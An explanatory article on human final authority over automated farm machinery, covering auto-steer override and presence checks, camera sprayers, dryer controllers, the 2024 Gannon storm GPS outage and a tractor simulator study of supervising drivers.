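# Human final authority over automated farm machinery: overriding steering, sprayers and grain dryers

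## Final authority, override and the division of work on a farm machine

Automated farm machinery does part of its work without continuous human input. A tractor steers along a line computed from satellite positions, a sprayer opens its nozzles only over weeds, and a dryer adjusts itself to the moisture of the grain passing through it. Nearly all such machines still have a person assigned to them. Final authority is the power to make the final decision about what a machine does, whether by taking over, stopping it, refusing its proposal or setting its limits. An override is any human action that replaces or cancels what the automation is doing. A machine is often safer when somebody can step in, but how much safer depends on whether that person has the time, information and practice to do it well.

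### A day in October

This example of an October day on a farm that grows corn and winter wheat is a composite, based mostly on instructions from manufacturers and dealers. In the morning, one worker sows wheat with a tractor on automatic steering. She sets a guidance line on the display, drives the tractor onto it and presses a switch, and the system then follows the line. At the end of the row she turns onto the next pass herself, and turning the wheel is enough to disengage the system. John Deere, the American manufacturer, tells users of its AutoTrac steering that they are also responsible for avoiding collisions while the system steers.

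On a field already harvested, a second worker sprays the weeds in the stubble. His sprayer carries 36 cameras, which scan 2,500 square feet a second, according to Messenger News' *John Deere* (2025). Software picks out the weeds and opens the nozzles above them. The worker does most of his part before he sets off. Following a dealer's instructions, Koenig Equipment's *John Deere See & Spray*, he sets the detection sensitivity on a scale from 1 to 5, the size of the patch sprayed around each plant, and the application rate. He also checks that every camera and image processor shows green on the display. In the field, he can press a button to go back to broadcast spraying, which covers the whole width of the boom.

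A continuous-flow dryer has been running beside the bins since before dawn. Its controller varies the unload rate, the speed at which grain leaves the dryer, which determines how long the grain stays in the heat. Grain Systems' *PNEG-1743 Vision for Tower Dryers* gives about 15% moisture as the usual target for corn. A person first had to bring the grain close to the target by hand. Sukup, another maker, tells the operator to adjust the unload speed manually, to wait between changes for at least a third of the time the dryer takes to turn over its whole load, and to switch to automatic only when the grain is within 0.5% of the target moisture. After that, he can monitor the dryer from the sprayer cab with a phone app sold by GSI, Grain Systems' brand. The app shows moisture and temperature, sends alerts, and lets him change the unload speed or stop the dryer.

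The people on this farm decide which field comes first, where the guidance line runs, how small a weed is worth killing and how dry the corn should be. They also handle anything unplanned. Money affects which work they leave to machines. Finlay Wood, who ran off-road autonomy at the guidance company Trimble, told the trade magazine Farm Equipment around the end of 2022 that growers still wanted to be present at planting and harvest because so much of the year's income depends on those periods. He expected machines to take over repetitive tasks first.

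### Control, authority and responsibility

Control, authority and responsibility are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. Control, in the narrow sense used here, belongs to whoever or whatever moves an actuator, such as the steering valve, the nozzle valve or the metering roll that lets grain out of the dryer. Authority belongs to whoever makes the final decision. Responsibility falls on whoever answers for the result.

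When the driver of a tractor switches on automatic steering, the system takes control, but she keeps authority because she can end the automatic steering by taking the wheel. She also has responsibility, at least according to the manufacturer; John Deere wrote in a 2011 manual that the operator "is always responsible for the machine path". Toro, which sells a comparable system for its own sprayers, warns that the console does not detect obstacles or hazards. The driver therefore has to watch for these and answer for them, though a notice in a manual does not settle what a court would decide after an accident.

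An operator can also lose authority over a setting gradually, without noticing. Grain Systems' *Moisture control options* describes a dryer feature that continually averages the unload rate and, once an hour, replaces the controller's middle setpoint with that average. The operator keeps final authority as long as he can switch the unload back to manual. But the setpoint chosen in the morning may have changed by noon, and he has to check to find out.

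Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) draw a related distinction in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, a study of American rules on autonomous weapons and self-driving cars. Direct control concerns whether a human operator can override the machine's decision, and indirect control concerns how far one can trust the system to perform. The paper quotes an American delegation to an international expert group on autonomous weapons, which pointed out that an operator who approves recommended strikes by reflex has control over each strike but exercises hardly any judgement. A farm worker who taps "yes" at every weed a camera proposes would similarly have formal authority while the software in effect made the choice, though with far less at stake.

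### The forms of override

Taking over requires the most skill because the operator must immediately do the task by hand, such as steering around a bystander or setting the dryer's unload speed after a moisture sensor has failed. Stopping the machine takes less skill, but the consequences vary widely. A tractor can usually stand in the middle of a field without harm, whereas a stopped dryer is still full of damp corn while the combine continues to harvest more.

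An operator can refuse an action only if the machine proposes it first. If the machine waits for approval, an inattentive operator delays the work, but if it goes ahead unless somebody objects within a few seconds, the operator's inattention counts as consent.

Changing a machine's settings affects its future decisions, often thousands at once, and the operator cannot know in advance which ones will change. Tom Wolf, a spraying specialist, describes a tradeoff of this kind in Sprayers 101's *John Deere See & Spray Select*, which covers a camera sprayer that Deere launched in 2021. An operator can hold a weed in front of the camera and raise the sensitivity until the system detects it, but higher sensitivity also causes more false detections, which put more herbicide on bare ground.

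The operator can also decide not to start. This decision cancels nothing, since nothing is running yet, but it belongs with the others because it has the same effect and the machine sets no deadline for it. Wolf notes that the 2021 sprayer needed daylight and that Deere advised against using it within 30 minutes of dawn or dusk. John Deere's *See & Spray Select* now offers a light above every camera, so the operator has a harder judgement to make than when he could go by the clock.

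### Four stages of a task

Calling a machine "automated" doesn't specify which part of the job is automated. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides any task, whether a human or a machine performs it, into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each stage to a different extent. A smoke alarm, for instance, automates the first two stages and leaves the rest to whoever hears it. The table applies this scheme to the three machines of the October day.

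| Stage | Automatic steering | Spot spraying | Continuous-flow drying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Receiver fixes the position. Driver watches for people and obstacles. | Cameras photograph the ground. Operator checks that all of them work. | Sensors read temperature or moisture. Operator measures the grain to calibrate them. |
| Analysing it | System computes the distance from the line. Driver judges whether the line suits the ground. | Software separates weeds from soil or crop. Operator sets the sensitivity. | Controller compares readings with a reference. Operator judges whether the reference is right. |
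| Choosing an action | System selects a steering correction. Driver chooses line, speed and when to leave the line. | Software selects nozzles. Operator sets patch size, rate and spraying mode. | Controller selects an unload rate. Operator sets the target. |
| Carrying it out | System turns the wheels. Driver turns at the row end. | Valves open and close. Operator can switch to broadcast. | Metering roll releases grain. Operator starts and stops the dryer. |

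The human's work differs by machine. A tractor driver must continuously supply information that the system lacks. Sprayer and dryer operators mainly make choices beforehand, and an error in those choices has lasting effects. Grain Systems' *Variable moisture* describes a dryer mode in which the controller, within a minute of the switch to automatic, takes the current state of its sensors as the reference for all later adjustments. If the corn is too wet at that moment, the controller will keep adjusting the dryer to produce corn that is too wet.

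The trade prefers to rank automation on a single scale. Farm Equipment reproduces one with five levels, where level 3 means the operator has hands and eyes off but mind on. Such a scale is handy for comparing whole machines, but it gives a sprayer one number even if software picks every nozzle while a driver does all the turning. Devitt (2021), in *Cognitive factors that affect the adoption of autonomous agriculture*, makes a distinction that doesn't follow these levels. She classes auto-steer as automatic because it follows preset rules and behaves predictably, and a machine that finds and removes weeds as partly autonomous because it copes with uncertainty and arrives at actions that nobody scripted. An operator can tell fairly easily when a tractor has left its line, but will find it much harder to tell when a classifier has begun to overlook one species of weed.

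Jamieson and Skraaning, in an exchange with another researcher, agreed that models like the four-stage model may fail to describe what operators do in real, complex systems. The table sorts the work and shows where a person could intervene, but it does not show whether that person would do so in time.

### Why a right to override can be empty

The classic account of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses chemical plants, power stations and flight decks, where designers automate what they can and leave a human to monitor the process and take over when something goes wrong. Skill at manual control fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice when taking over, just when the process needs more skill than usual. The expert also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant, which manual operators would come in a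 quarter to half an hour before their shift to get. Monitoring doesn't provide that feel either, since vigilance studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. And if the designers installed the computer because it decides faster and on more data than a person, no person can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Operators may therefore have the right to override the system but be in no condition to use it.

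She argues from other people's studies rather than an experiment of her own, and her argument applies to some farm work better than others. Her point about fading skill is weak for a driver who steers by hand at the end of every row, though a system that also automates the turn takes that practice away. Watching a tractor hold a straight line for half an hour is very much the situation she had in mind. The spot sprayer is the clearest case of decisions too fast to check. According to Wolf, the 2021 model's camera views about 1.5 metres ahead, and the machine's top speed is 12 miles an hour with its nozzles pointing straight down. At that speed the sprayer covers the 1.5 metres in less than three tenths of a second. The operator can't veto a single nozzle, so his authority is limited to the settings and the button for broadcast spraying.

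The dryer is a small process plant, so it comes closest to Bainbridge's examples. She warned that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it until the trend can no longer be corrected, and argued that automatic systems "should fail obviously". A dryer controller that resets its own setpoint every hour could hide a sensor fault in this way if the sensor drifted slowly enough.

Bainbridge also noticed that people use overrides when there is no emergency. At one automated plant, managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She told the story to show how much skill matters to those who have it, and a farmer who likes to steer will understand why the operators did this.

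Baxter and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation*, revisited three domains after almost thirty years and found that systems had become faster and more reliable but the ironies persisted. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, argue that the usual remedies, including training, procedures and more automation, can also enlarge the problem they are meant to reduce. Devitt adds a disadvantage peculiar to farming. Farmers in a tractor cab see, hear and smell many things unrelated to the task, which they later use to plan. Outside the cab, they gain time for strategy but know less about the field when they have to make a decision. Her case rests on reasoning about cognition, not on measurements of farmers, though it seems unlikely to be wholly wrong.

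### Five questions for every case

For these reasons, saying only that an operator can override a machine explains very little. Five questions are more useful, and they need to be answered for every case in the following sections.

1. What can the person override? It may be the whole machine, one function or only the settings. The sprayer operator can change how the software treats all weeds and has no say over any particular weed.

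2. How much time does the person have? The interval runs from the first sign of trouble to the last moment at which action still helps, and a slow process uses up part of it after the decision. Grain that is already halfway through a dryer has had half its heat, whatever the operator does to the unload rate now. For failures that develop within a few seconds, Bainbridge held that only a reliable automatic response would do, and that where none is possible and the cost of failure is unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

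3. On what information does the person act? A driver in the cab has the windscreen. Somebody with a phone has the readings that the app's designers chose to include.

4. What happens if nobody acts? The machine may stop, carry on, or switch to a fallback, which is what it does by itself when it can no longer do the automated task properly. On a camera sprayer the operator chooses the fallback in advance, so even inaction can carry out an earlier human decision. Unattended machines are no thought experiment: Craig Rupp, the founder of the autonomy company Sabanto, told Farm Equipment that his tractors had worked from nine in the evening until about six in the morning with no one watching them.

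5. What can no operator override? Some limits are conditions for starting. AutoTrac will not engage unless the driver is seated and the tractor points within 80 degrees of the line. Others are interlocks, protective devices that stop or block a machine whatever the operator or the controller commands. In a test report on an older grain dryer, the Alberta machinery centre AFMRC described a circuit that cuts the fuel to the burner if the flame goes out, the fan stops or the drying air gets too hot. An operator with wet corn waiting might well want the burner back on, and the circuit denies him that choice until someone has dealt with the fault.

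## Automatic steering with a driver in the seat

American farmers use automated guidance on 72% of the planted area, according to statistics cited in *Impact of the Gannon Storm on corn production across the Midwestern USA* (Griffin, Knipp and colleagues, 2025). A tractor driver with automatic steering can step in more easily than most people who supervise farm machines, because she sits at the wheel, sees the field and can take over with one movement. But she may not notice in time that she has to steer, and steering by hand may not be enough to keep the work going.

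### How the tractor follows a line

A receiver on the cab roof calculates its position from the travel times of satellite signals. This position is too inaccurate for planting, so the receiver also needs a correction. The correction usually comes from a second receiver at a known point, which compares its true position with the one it calculates from the satellites and sends out the difference. Griffin and colleagues describe the corrections available to American farmers. WAAS, a free service that the Federal Aviation Administration developed for aircraft, is accurate enough for mapping and spreading fertilizer. Manufacturers sell more accurate corrections delivered by satellite, such as John Deere's StarFire. Real-time kinematic (RTK) correction, which comes from a base station or a network of them, reduces the error to less than an inch and keeps a line in the same place for months. Farmers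 need this repeatability when a sprayer or harvester has to follow the rows that the planter made.

To create a line, the driver typically marks one point at the start of the first pass and another at the end. The display draws a line through both and copies it across the field at intervals equal to the implement's width. The controller continually measures the tractor's distance from the nearest line and its angle to that line, and turns the wheels to reduce both. When a slope tilts the tractor by 5 degrees, an antenna 3 m above the ground moves about 26 cm sideways, so Deere's system includes a terrain compensation module that corrects for the tilt.

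The steering calculation does not include obstacles such as a ditch, a parked pickup or a child, so the tractor will follow its line into any of them unless the driver intervenes.

### Engaging AutoTrac and leaving it

John Deere's AutoTrac shows its state as a pie with four quarters. According to the company, the driver needs an activated licence, a compatible steering unit without active faults, a guidance track, and valid GPS and StarFire signals. The driver then enables AutoTrac by selecting "Steer On". In this "enabled" state, the display shows three quarters of the pie, and the tractor is ready to steer itself but is not yet doing so.

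Once on a track, the driver presses the resume switch and AutoTrac takes over the steering. Besides the seat and heading conditions, the tractor must be moving below the maximum speed, the terrain compensation module must be on, and the tractor must be within 40% of the track spacing from the line, which is 4.8 m for tracks 12 m apart. In reverse, AutoTrac stays engaged for 45 seconds. The driver must then select a forward gear before it will engage in reverse again.

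The driver can disengage AutoTrac automatic steering by turning the steering wheel, switching the on-screen button to "Steer Off", or slowing below 0.5 km/h (0.1 km/h on certain machines). Stopping for someone in the machine's path therefore also disengages it, and the driver has to press the resume switch again after moving off.

AutoTrac also disengages on its own. On machines with a seat switch, it does so when the driver has been out of the seat for more than 7 seconds, and on machines that monitor activity instead, after 7 minutes without any. A 2011 John Deere manual lists two further conditions: a speed above 30 km/h, and a correction signal that has dropped from RTK or the better StarFire service to WAAS quality for more than three minutes. Another list in the same manual gives the seat limit as 5 seconds rather than 7. The difference matters little in the field, but a driver should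 not rely on the exact number.

After an ordinary turn at the end of a row, the driver lines the tractor up with the next track and presses resume. Some machines also have a separate road and resume switch. Turning this switch off reduces the AutoTrac status pie to one quarter and starts a 30-second timer. If she turns it back on within that time, AutoTrac returns to the enabled state and she can engage it by pressing resume once. If the 30 seconds have passed, she must first enable AutoTrac again on the display.

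A driver can leave automatic steering with a single movement, but returning to it takes a deliberate command under several conditions. This is sensible because an unwanted disengagement usually leaves a crooked row, while an unwanted engagement could turn the wheels when somebody is standing beside them. However, a driver who accidentally disengages AutoTrac by brushing against the wheel may believe it is still steering.

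While AutoTrac steers, the driver must still turn at the end of the path and avoid collisions. In its 2011 safety instructions, John Deere told drivers to take the wheel to avoid bystanders and obstacles, to choose a speed that suited the visibility, and to stop work if they could no longer make out people in the machine's path.

### What a presence check proves

Most of these duties assume that the driver is paying attention, but the machine can only check that someone is present. Deere's tractors generally do this with a seat switch, and its XUV utility vehicles use the seatbelt. John Deere's *AutoTrac Controller* (2011), a manual for one version of the system, describes an activity monitor that works only if the seat switch is missing or out of order. The monitor requires an input to the display every 7 minutes. If there is none, a message warns that AutoTrac will deactivate in 15 seconds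 unless the driver presses the resume switch or acknowledges the message. On such a machine, a broken seat switch lengthens the allowed absence from 7 seconds to 7 minutes.

Raven's RS1 steering system detects the operator by measuring the voltage in the seat circuit. The user sets limits for this voltage and checks them by standing up and sitting down again. If the reading is on the right side of the limits, the system treats the operator as present. Raven now belongs to the machinery group CNH.

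At 10 km/h, a common planting speed, a tractor travels 2.8 m per second, which is about 19 m in 7 seconds and about 1.2 km in 7 minutes. The table repeats the calculation for the highest forward speeds that John Deere's *Minimum and Maximum Speeds* gives for integrated AutoTrac. These are system limits, well above the speed of most field work.

| Machine | Speed | Distance in 7 seconds | Distance in 7 minutes |
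|---|---|---|---|
| Tractor while planting | 10 km/h | 19 m | 1.2 km |
| Combine at its limit | 22 km/h | 43 m | 2.6 km |
| Wheeled row-crop tractor at its limit | 36 km/h | 70 m | 4.2 km |
| Sprayer at its limit | 40 km/h | 78 m | 4.7 km |

The 7-minute check is weaker than it looks because a tractor can finish many rows in less than 7 minutes. At 10 km/h, a half-mile row takes a little under five minutes. If the driver loses consciousness just after pressing resume, the tractor will reach the headland, the strip where it turns, about two minutes before the monitor prompts her to respond. If she is well, she presses resume for the next pass, which resets the monitor before its warning appears.

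A seat switch detects whether somebody is sitting on the seat, and an activity monitor checks whether somebody has touched a control in the last seven minutes. The seat switch stops a driver from setting the tractor on its line and climbing down to do something else. But a driver who is asleep, on the phone or watching the planter behind her passes the seat test as easily as one who is looking ahead. The switch also can't measure how long a supervising driver takes to react, which researchers have measured in simulators.

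Humpal and Baillie (2022) explain in *Automation*, an Australian overview for grain growers, why manufacturers require an operator. Satellite steering, automatic end-of-row sequences and radio links could already be combined into a tractor that ran by itself. Manufacturers added mechanisms to ensure that an operator was present because their machines could not detect obstacles. The seat switch compensates for this only if the person in the seat watches for obstacles.

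Every condition on Deere's list disengages the automatic steering without braking the tractor. If a driver falls from the cab, AutoTrac will stop steering after 7 seconds, but whether the tractor stops depends on other devices.

Well-documented accidents with automatic steering engaged are hard to find in public sources. That is weak evidence of safety, since accident reports may not mention whether the system was on. A death involving a tractor without automatic steering shows the danger of leaving the seat. *Orchard Tractor Operator Dies When Run Over*, from Washington State's programme on workplace deaths (WA FACE), advises employers to consider tractors with interlocks that cut off both the drive to the wheels and the power take-off, the shaft that powers the implement, when the operator leaves the seat. Such an interlock gives a person on the ground protection that releasing the steering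 does not.

### What the international standard covers

The safety standard for these systems is ISO 10975, whose second edition is *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2023). It covers automatic steering fitted at the factory and kits that owners add later. It excludes machines that need no on-board operator for primary control, such as driverless tractors, and systems that were on the market before September 2023, which must include a large part of those now in use. It also leaves the integrity of complex electronic control systems to other standards, so it does not set requirements for faults deep in the steering electronics, which a driver would have most trouble diagnosing.

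The first edition, ISO's *Tractors and machinery for agriculture* (2009), turned human authority into measurable requirements. It defined an auto-guidance system as one that assists the operator, who "remains at all times in primary control". The system had to start up disabled and could begin steering only on the operator's command. It had to show its state on a visual indicator and sound a signal at each change into or out of active steering, which helps a driver who has brushed the wheel by accident.

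ISO also specified how easily the driver must be able to take over. Depending on what the system measured, it had to release the steering if the driver turned the wheel at 50 degrees a second or faster, or by 30 degrees or more. The force needed could not exceed 250 newtons, roughly the weight of a 25 kg sack. Manufacturers could make the system more sensitive, but a slow, slight correction did not have to count as an override. A nudge of the wheel may therefore release the steering on one machine but not on another.

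The limit was 10 seconds "after an indication" that the driver was not present or not active, and AutoTrac's 7 seconds met it. But the clause did not limit how long an activity monitor could wait before checking for such an indication, so a seven-minute interval did not conflict with it. A system that steered only by satellite also had to stop steering when the signals no longer gave its position with the desired accuracy.

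These figures come from the 2009 edition, and its successor may not include them all. According to the foreword in the successor's final draft, ISO added requirements on limits of operation, installation instructions for retrofitted systems, and conditions in a clause that, judging by its number, lists the events that end automatic steering.

### Cameras that find the rows

A sprayer in a standing crop has to follow the rows as they actually grew, which may not match the satellite line showing where the planter was meant to go. John Deere's *AutoTrac Vision system* lists situations in which satellite steering may not follow the actual rows: the farmer planted without AutoTrac, the guidance lines from planting are unavailable, the GPS position has drifted, or the crop stands in tilled strips or ridges.

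AutoTrac Vision adds a camera. Row-finding software typically separates green pixels from brown soil, looks for parallel green bands at the known row spacing, and measures how far the machine is from the middle of the gap between rows. The controller can then use that distance as it would use the distance from a satellite guidance line.

The method needs visible bands, which the crop provides for only part of the season. For the first AutoTrac Vision, John Deere's *AutoTrac Vision Guidance Tool* gives a minimum crop height of 4 to 6 inches in corn, soybeans and cotton. For the newer version, a dealer page, Taylor Messick's *AutoTrac Vision 2.0 Vision Guidance System*, gives a range from 4 inches to 90% canopy, when leaves hide nearly all the soil. The software can mistake thick weeds between the rows for crop because both are green, and a stretch of missing plants leaves it with nothing to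 follow. Dark cabbages and crops of mixed colour are hard to pick out in an ordinary image, so one supplier offers a camera that is sensitive to near infrared. Strong sun and hard shadows also make the image harder to read.

Other sensors avoid some of these problems. John Deere also sells RowSense, whose feelers touch the maize stalks and work well in straight rows once the plants are around 1.2 m tall. Humpal and Baillie list three systems from the German manufacturer CLAAS. AUTO PILOT detects maize rows mechanically, LASER PILOT follows the cut edge of a cereal crop, and CAM PILOT steers by stereo camera in grass harvesting. A stereo camera has two lenses and can measure distance, so it can detect a ridge of cut grass by its height even where the grass and stubble are the same green.

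Camera steering also changes where the driver looks. Deer Equipment's *AutoTrac RowSense Sprayer*, in which the dealer reproduces Deere's sales text, reports an eye-tracking study in which drivers spent less time looking forward with AutoTrac Vision. Deere lists greater attention to other functions as a benefit, and a sprayer driver does have a boom and nozzles to watch. But she is still responsible for avoiding collisions, which requires looking forward. Deere also advertises an increase in speed from 14 mph to as much as 18 mph with the first version and 22 mph with the second. In five seconds, a sprayer covers 31 m at 14 mph and 49 m at 22 mph. A sales text is poor evidence of how much less drivers look forward, but a decrease is plausible because much of the camera's purpose is to relieve them of the need to look ahead.

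On a camera-steered hoe, the driver or a satellite system steers the tractor, while a camera guides the hoe, which slides sideways on its own hydraulics to keep the blades between the rows. An error of a few centimetres can cut out the crop, so one maker sells a manual override box with two switches. The first switches from camera guidance to manual control. The second moves the hoe left or right only while the driver holds it, then springs back to the centre. A console in the cab shows live video, and the guidance stops automatically when the driver lifts the hoe at the end of the row.

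The box gives her full authority over the position of the hoe, but she may well use it late. If the software locks onto a line of weeds at 10 km/h and she needs three seconds to notice and reach for the switch, the hoe will have travelled more than 8 m by then, across every row it covers. She can still save the rest of the field, but not the plants already cut.

### Handing over the turn at the end of the row

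With AutoTrac as described so far, the driver still turns the tractor herself. CNH, which makes Case IH and New Holland tractors, also automates the headland turn, in stages. Lisa Jackson, its vice-president for user experience and design, describes them in an article for an industry magazine. The operator first makes the turn by hand while the system monitors it. The system then suggests improvements. It carries out the turn without her hands on the wheel only after she has given it the responsibility.

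How she can override the system changes with each stage. In the first, there is nothing to override. In the second, she can refuse a proposal without hurrying. In the third, she has to take over from a moving machine near the edge of the field, where there are often fences and ditches. Staging has a clear advantage over a system that turns by itself from the first day, because she has compared its proposals with her own turn before she accepts them. But her approval also covers later turns, including those where the ground has become soft or somebody has parked a trailer in the way.

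Jackson presents the sequence as a way to earn farmers' trust, and gives no figures on how often the automatic turn goes wrong. Drivers can trust the system more than its reliability justifies, and one who has watched fifty good turns may pay less attention to the next. A driver who hands over the turn also loses regular practice at the wheel. She no longer shows every few minutes that she is awake and able to steer, and her turns were better evidence of that than a seat switch is.

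### The satellite outage of May 2024

A geomagnetic storm, not driver inattention, caused the most thoroughly studied failure of automatic steering. The storm was the strongest in twenty years and reached the Earth on 10 May 2024, while farmers in the American Midwest were planting corn. Researchers call it the Gannon Storm, after the space-weather scientist Jennifer Gannon. Griffin and colleagues explain that energetic particles stripped electrons from atoms in the upper atmosphere, and the electron content above parts of the corn belt rose from less than 10 total electron content units to more than 60. Satellite signals passing through this disturbed layer fluctuate in strength and phase, so a receiver may calculate a wrong position or lose the signal.

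*Spatio-Temporal Evolution of Mid-Latitude GPS Scintillation and Position Errors* (2025), by Waqar Younas and colleagues, reports GPS position errors of up to 70 m in the central United States during the May 2024 solar storm. According to Live Science's *May 2024 solar storm cost $500 million in damages to farmers* (2025), the team used close to 100 receivers fixed to the ground for earthquake research, so any apparent movement had to be an error. The worst disruption lasted about six hours, and conditions stayed unsettled for up to two days. The figures do not show how far any particular tractor went off course, which would also have depended on its receiver and correction service.

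The correction services themselves added to the errors. RTK relies on the base station and the tractor receiving their signals through much the same atmosphere, which they don't when the disturbance differs from place to place. GPS World's *Analysis of geomagnetic storm shows need for mitigation during ionospheric disruptions* reports that network-based systems probably had errors for even longer for this reason. LandMark Implement, a Deere dealer in Kansas and Nebraska, advised customers to turn RTK off and called the accuracy of two StarFire services "extremely compromised", according to Construction Equipment's *Solar Activity Knocks Out GPS* (2024). A dealer's message reproduced by the blogger Bayou Renaissance Man (2024) says that base stations sent out faulty corrections, which caused drastic shifts in position and heading. A personal blog is a weak source, but the message is consistent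 with LandMark's warning and the GPS World analysis.

Faulty corrections are harder to handle than missing ones. If the signal disappears, automatic steering can disengage and the driver knows she has to steer, but if a wrong position looks valid, the controller may steer accurately towards the wrong place. Drivers reported jolting, freezing and steering problems, according to Space.com's *How the sun threatens your nuts*. These symptoms are noticeable, and in that sense the system failed obviously, as Bainbridge wanted, but the cause was much less obvious. MPR News' *Gannon solar storm cost corn growers a billion dollars* (2026) reports that many farmers suspected a mechanical fault until they talked to friends.

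Terry Griffin, an agricultural economist at Kansas State University and the lead author of the loss estimate, has since suggested that farmers who lose guidance check the bar chart of geomagnetic activity on the US Space Weather Prediction Center's website (Klaudt, 2025, *Could last year's Gannon space storm and GNSS outage impact farmers again?*). If the bars are green, the fault is probably local and the farmer should call the dealer. If they have been dark red for about nine hours, the cause is probably the sun. Checking the chart can spare the farmer a pointless repair, but it doesn't restore guidance.

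### Who could carry on by hand

Every driver could still take the steering wheel, but whether she could keep planting depended on the planter. Older planters have row markers, arms that scratch a line in the soil for the driver to follow on the next pass, so she can keep her passes parallel without a satellite. Griffin notes in slides on AgManager.info that some farmers without markers could follow tramlines, the permanent wheel tracks that certain farms use for every operation. Many farms kept planting without losing any time, according to Griffin and colleagues.

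Satellite guidance let manufacturers build planters without markers. Griffin (2024), in *How Will the GPS Outage on May 10 Affect US Farm Profitability?*, points out that this allowed planters to become much wider and left the farms that bought them more exposed to an outage. With no mark to aim at, a driver pulling a 40-foot planter can still steer but may not know where the next pass should go. Michelle O'Connor, who grows corn in Minnesota, told MPR News that her John Deere had no switch to go "manual" for planting.

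Even farmers who steered by hand lost automatic section control, which shuts off individual rows where the planter crosses ground that already has seed. Griffin and colleagues consider it infeasible for a person to do this manually. Some farmers may have waited for the satellites because double-planted seed is expensive. Others left uneven gaps between passes. In the message on the blog, the dealer warned of trouble for months afterwards, because the stored guidance lines would not match the rows when farmers returned to spray and harvest.

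### What the outage cost

Griffin and colleagues did not collect losses from farm accounts. They calculated them for a representative farm and multiplied. Griffin, in *SpaceWx Economics*, sets out the steps for Illinois:

1. A 40-foot planter travelling at 6.25 mph with a field efficiency of 70% plants 21.2 acres an hour. In an outage of four hours, it leaves about 85 acres unplanted.
2. Corn planted in the week of the storm reaches 98% of the average Illinois yield of 203 bushels an acre, or 199 bushels. If the farmer gets to those acres only three weeks later, they reach 74%, or 150 bushels. The delay costs 49 bushels an acre.
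3. Over 85 acres, that is somewhat more than 4,100 bushels, worth about $16,500 at $4 a bushel.
4. If 75% of the Illinois farms with satellite guidance used a vulnerable correction service, the loss fell on 18,040 farms and came to $298 million.

The same calculation for twelve Midwestern states gives a loss of between $69.6 million and $1.7 billion. The lower estimate assumes smaller planters, a vulnerable share of 25% and a shorter delay. Much of the difference comes from when farmers planted the missing acres. With the large planters and the 75% share, the loss is $282 million if they caught up a week later and $1.7 billion if they needed three weeks. A farm with spare planting capacity could have caught up within days and lost almost nothing.

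Press reports have replaced this range with single numbers. Farm Progress gave $500 million in 2024, Klaudt an "assumed" $565 million in 2025, and MPR News more than $1 billion in 2026. All three rely on Griffin's expertise, so they do not confirm one another. MPR News gives $17,000 as the average loss for affected farms in the High Plains, but in the 2025 study that amount is the top of the range for a representative farm in Illinois. Griffin and colleagues put the loss at a negligible one or two bushels an acre when spread over all American corn land, although their upper estimate works out at nearly five.

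Experts told MPR News in June 2026 that there had been no widespread upgrades since the storm. Griffin and colleagues doubt that early warnings would prevent most of the losses, because farmers who know when the satellites will fail still have a limited number of dry days to plant.

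## Simulator tests of drivers who supervise automation

Simulators let researchers measure how quickly a supervising driver notices a fault and whether she corrects it properly. The most detailed measurements for tractors come from one experiment at the University of Manitoba in Canada. Bashiri and Mann (2015), in *Impact of Automation on Drivers' Performance in Agricultural Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, concluded that drivers reacted faster and made fewer errors as the level of automation rose. But their figures show fewer errors only at the highest level, where the computer corrected the faults itself. When the computer only helped, drivers made more errors than they did without help.

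### The Manitoba experiment

Thirty students, 28 of them men, drove a simulator built around a real tractor cab. They were 18 to 25 years old and had driven tractors for 7.7 years on average. A curved screen showed the field ahead, two monitors behind the cab showed the implement, and a display next to the steering wheel showed the implement's readings. The implement was an air seeder, which uses a fan to blow seed and fertilizer into the soil. The driver had to clear blockages and keep the seed and fertilizer rates, fan speed, working depth and tool pressure within set ranges. The simulator introduced faults in the seeder at random times.

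Half the students steered by hand, while the other half had automatic steering and only needed to check the tractor's path on a map. After 15 minutes of training, every student drove five blocks of 12 minutes, each with a different level of support for the seeder. Bashiri and Mann took these levels from the four-stage model, and each level gave the computer one more stage of the task than the one before. They varied the order of the levels so that practice would not favour whichever came last.

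With no support, the driver had to spot the fault in the readings. With highlighting, as soon as a reading left its range, a box flashed around it. The next level added a diagnosis in words, and the one after that suggested what to do. Under full automation, the computer made the adjustment and then told the driver.

Bashiri and Mann measured reaction time from when a fault appeared to when the driver began to adjust something. They counted an error if the driver missed a fault, made an adjustment at the wrong time, adjusted the wrong parameter, or adjusted the right one in the wrong direction.

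| Support for the seeder | Example of a message | Mean reaction time | Mean errors per driver | Errors by all 30 drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2.04 s | 0.63 | 19 |
| Highlighting | None, only a flashing box | 2.25 s | 1.3 | 39 |
| Diagnosis | "Error: tool pressure" | 1.58 s | 1.13 | 34 |
| Suggested action | "Increase the tool pressure" | 1.46 s | 1.1 | 33 |
| Full automation | "The tool pressure is adjusted" | 0.66 s (computer) | 0.03 | 1 |

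The last column is the mean multiplied by 30 and rounded. It adds up to 126, the total that the paper reports.

### Faster reactions, more errors

Highlighting did not significantly speed drivers up (2.04 versus 2.25 seconds), but a diagnosis or a suggestion made them roughly half a second faster. At a planting speed of 10 km/h, half a second is about 1.4 m of travel, which hardly matters when the seed rate has drifted a little. Missing a fault can matter far more, since a driver who overlooks a blocked seeding unit for one half-mile pass leaves a strip about 800 m long without seed. The error counts are more important to a farmer because reaction times exclude faults that the driver never responds to.

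Drivers made 19 errors without support and 33 to 39 at each of the three partial levels. Each partial level was significantly worse than no support, and the three did not differ significantly from one another. The abstract's statement that errors decreased as automation increased leaves out this rise. Someone who read only the abstract might conclude that adding a warning to a display is a safe first step towards automation, but errors doubled at that step in this experiment.

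Bashiri and Mann attribute the low error count without support mainly to individual differences, as some students made many errors and others none. This explanation is weak on its own because every student drove at all five levels, so a careless student would have raised the count at each one. Individual differences could still matter if a few students coped especially badly with prompts, but then the prompts would be part of the cause.

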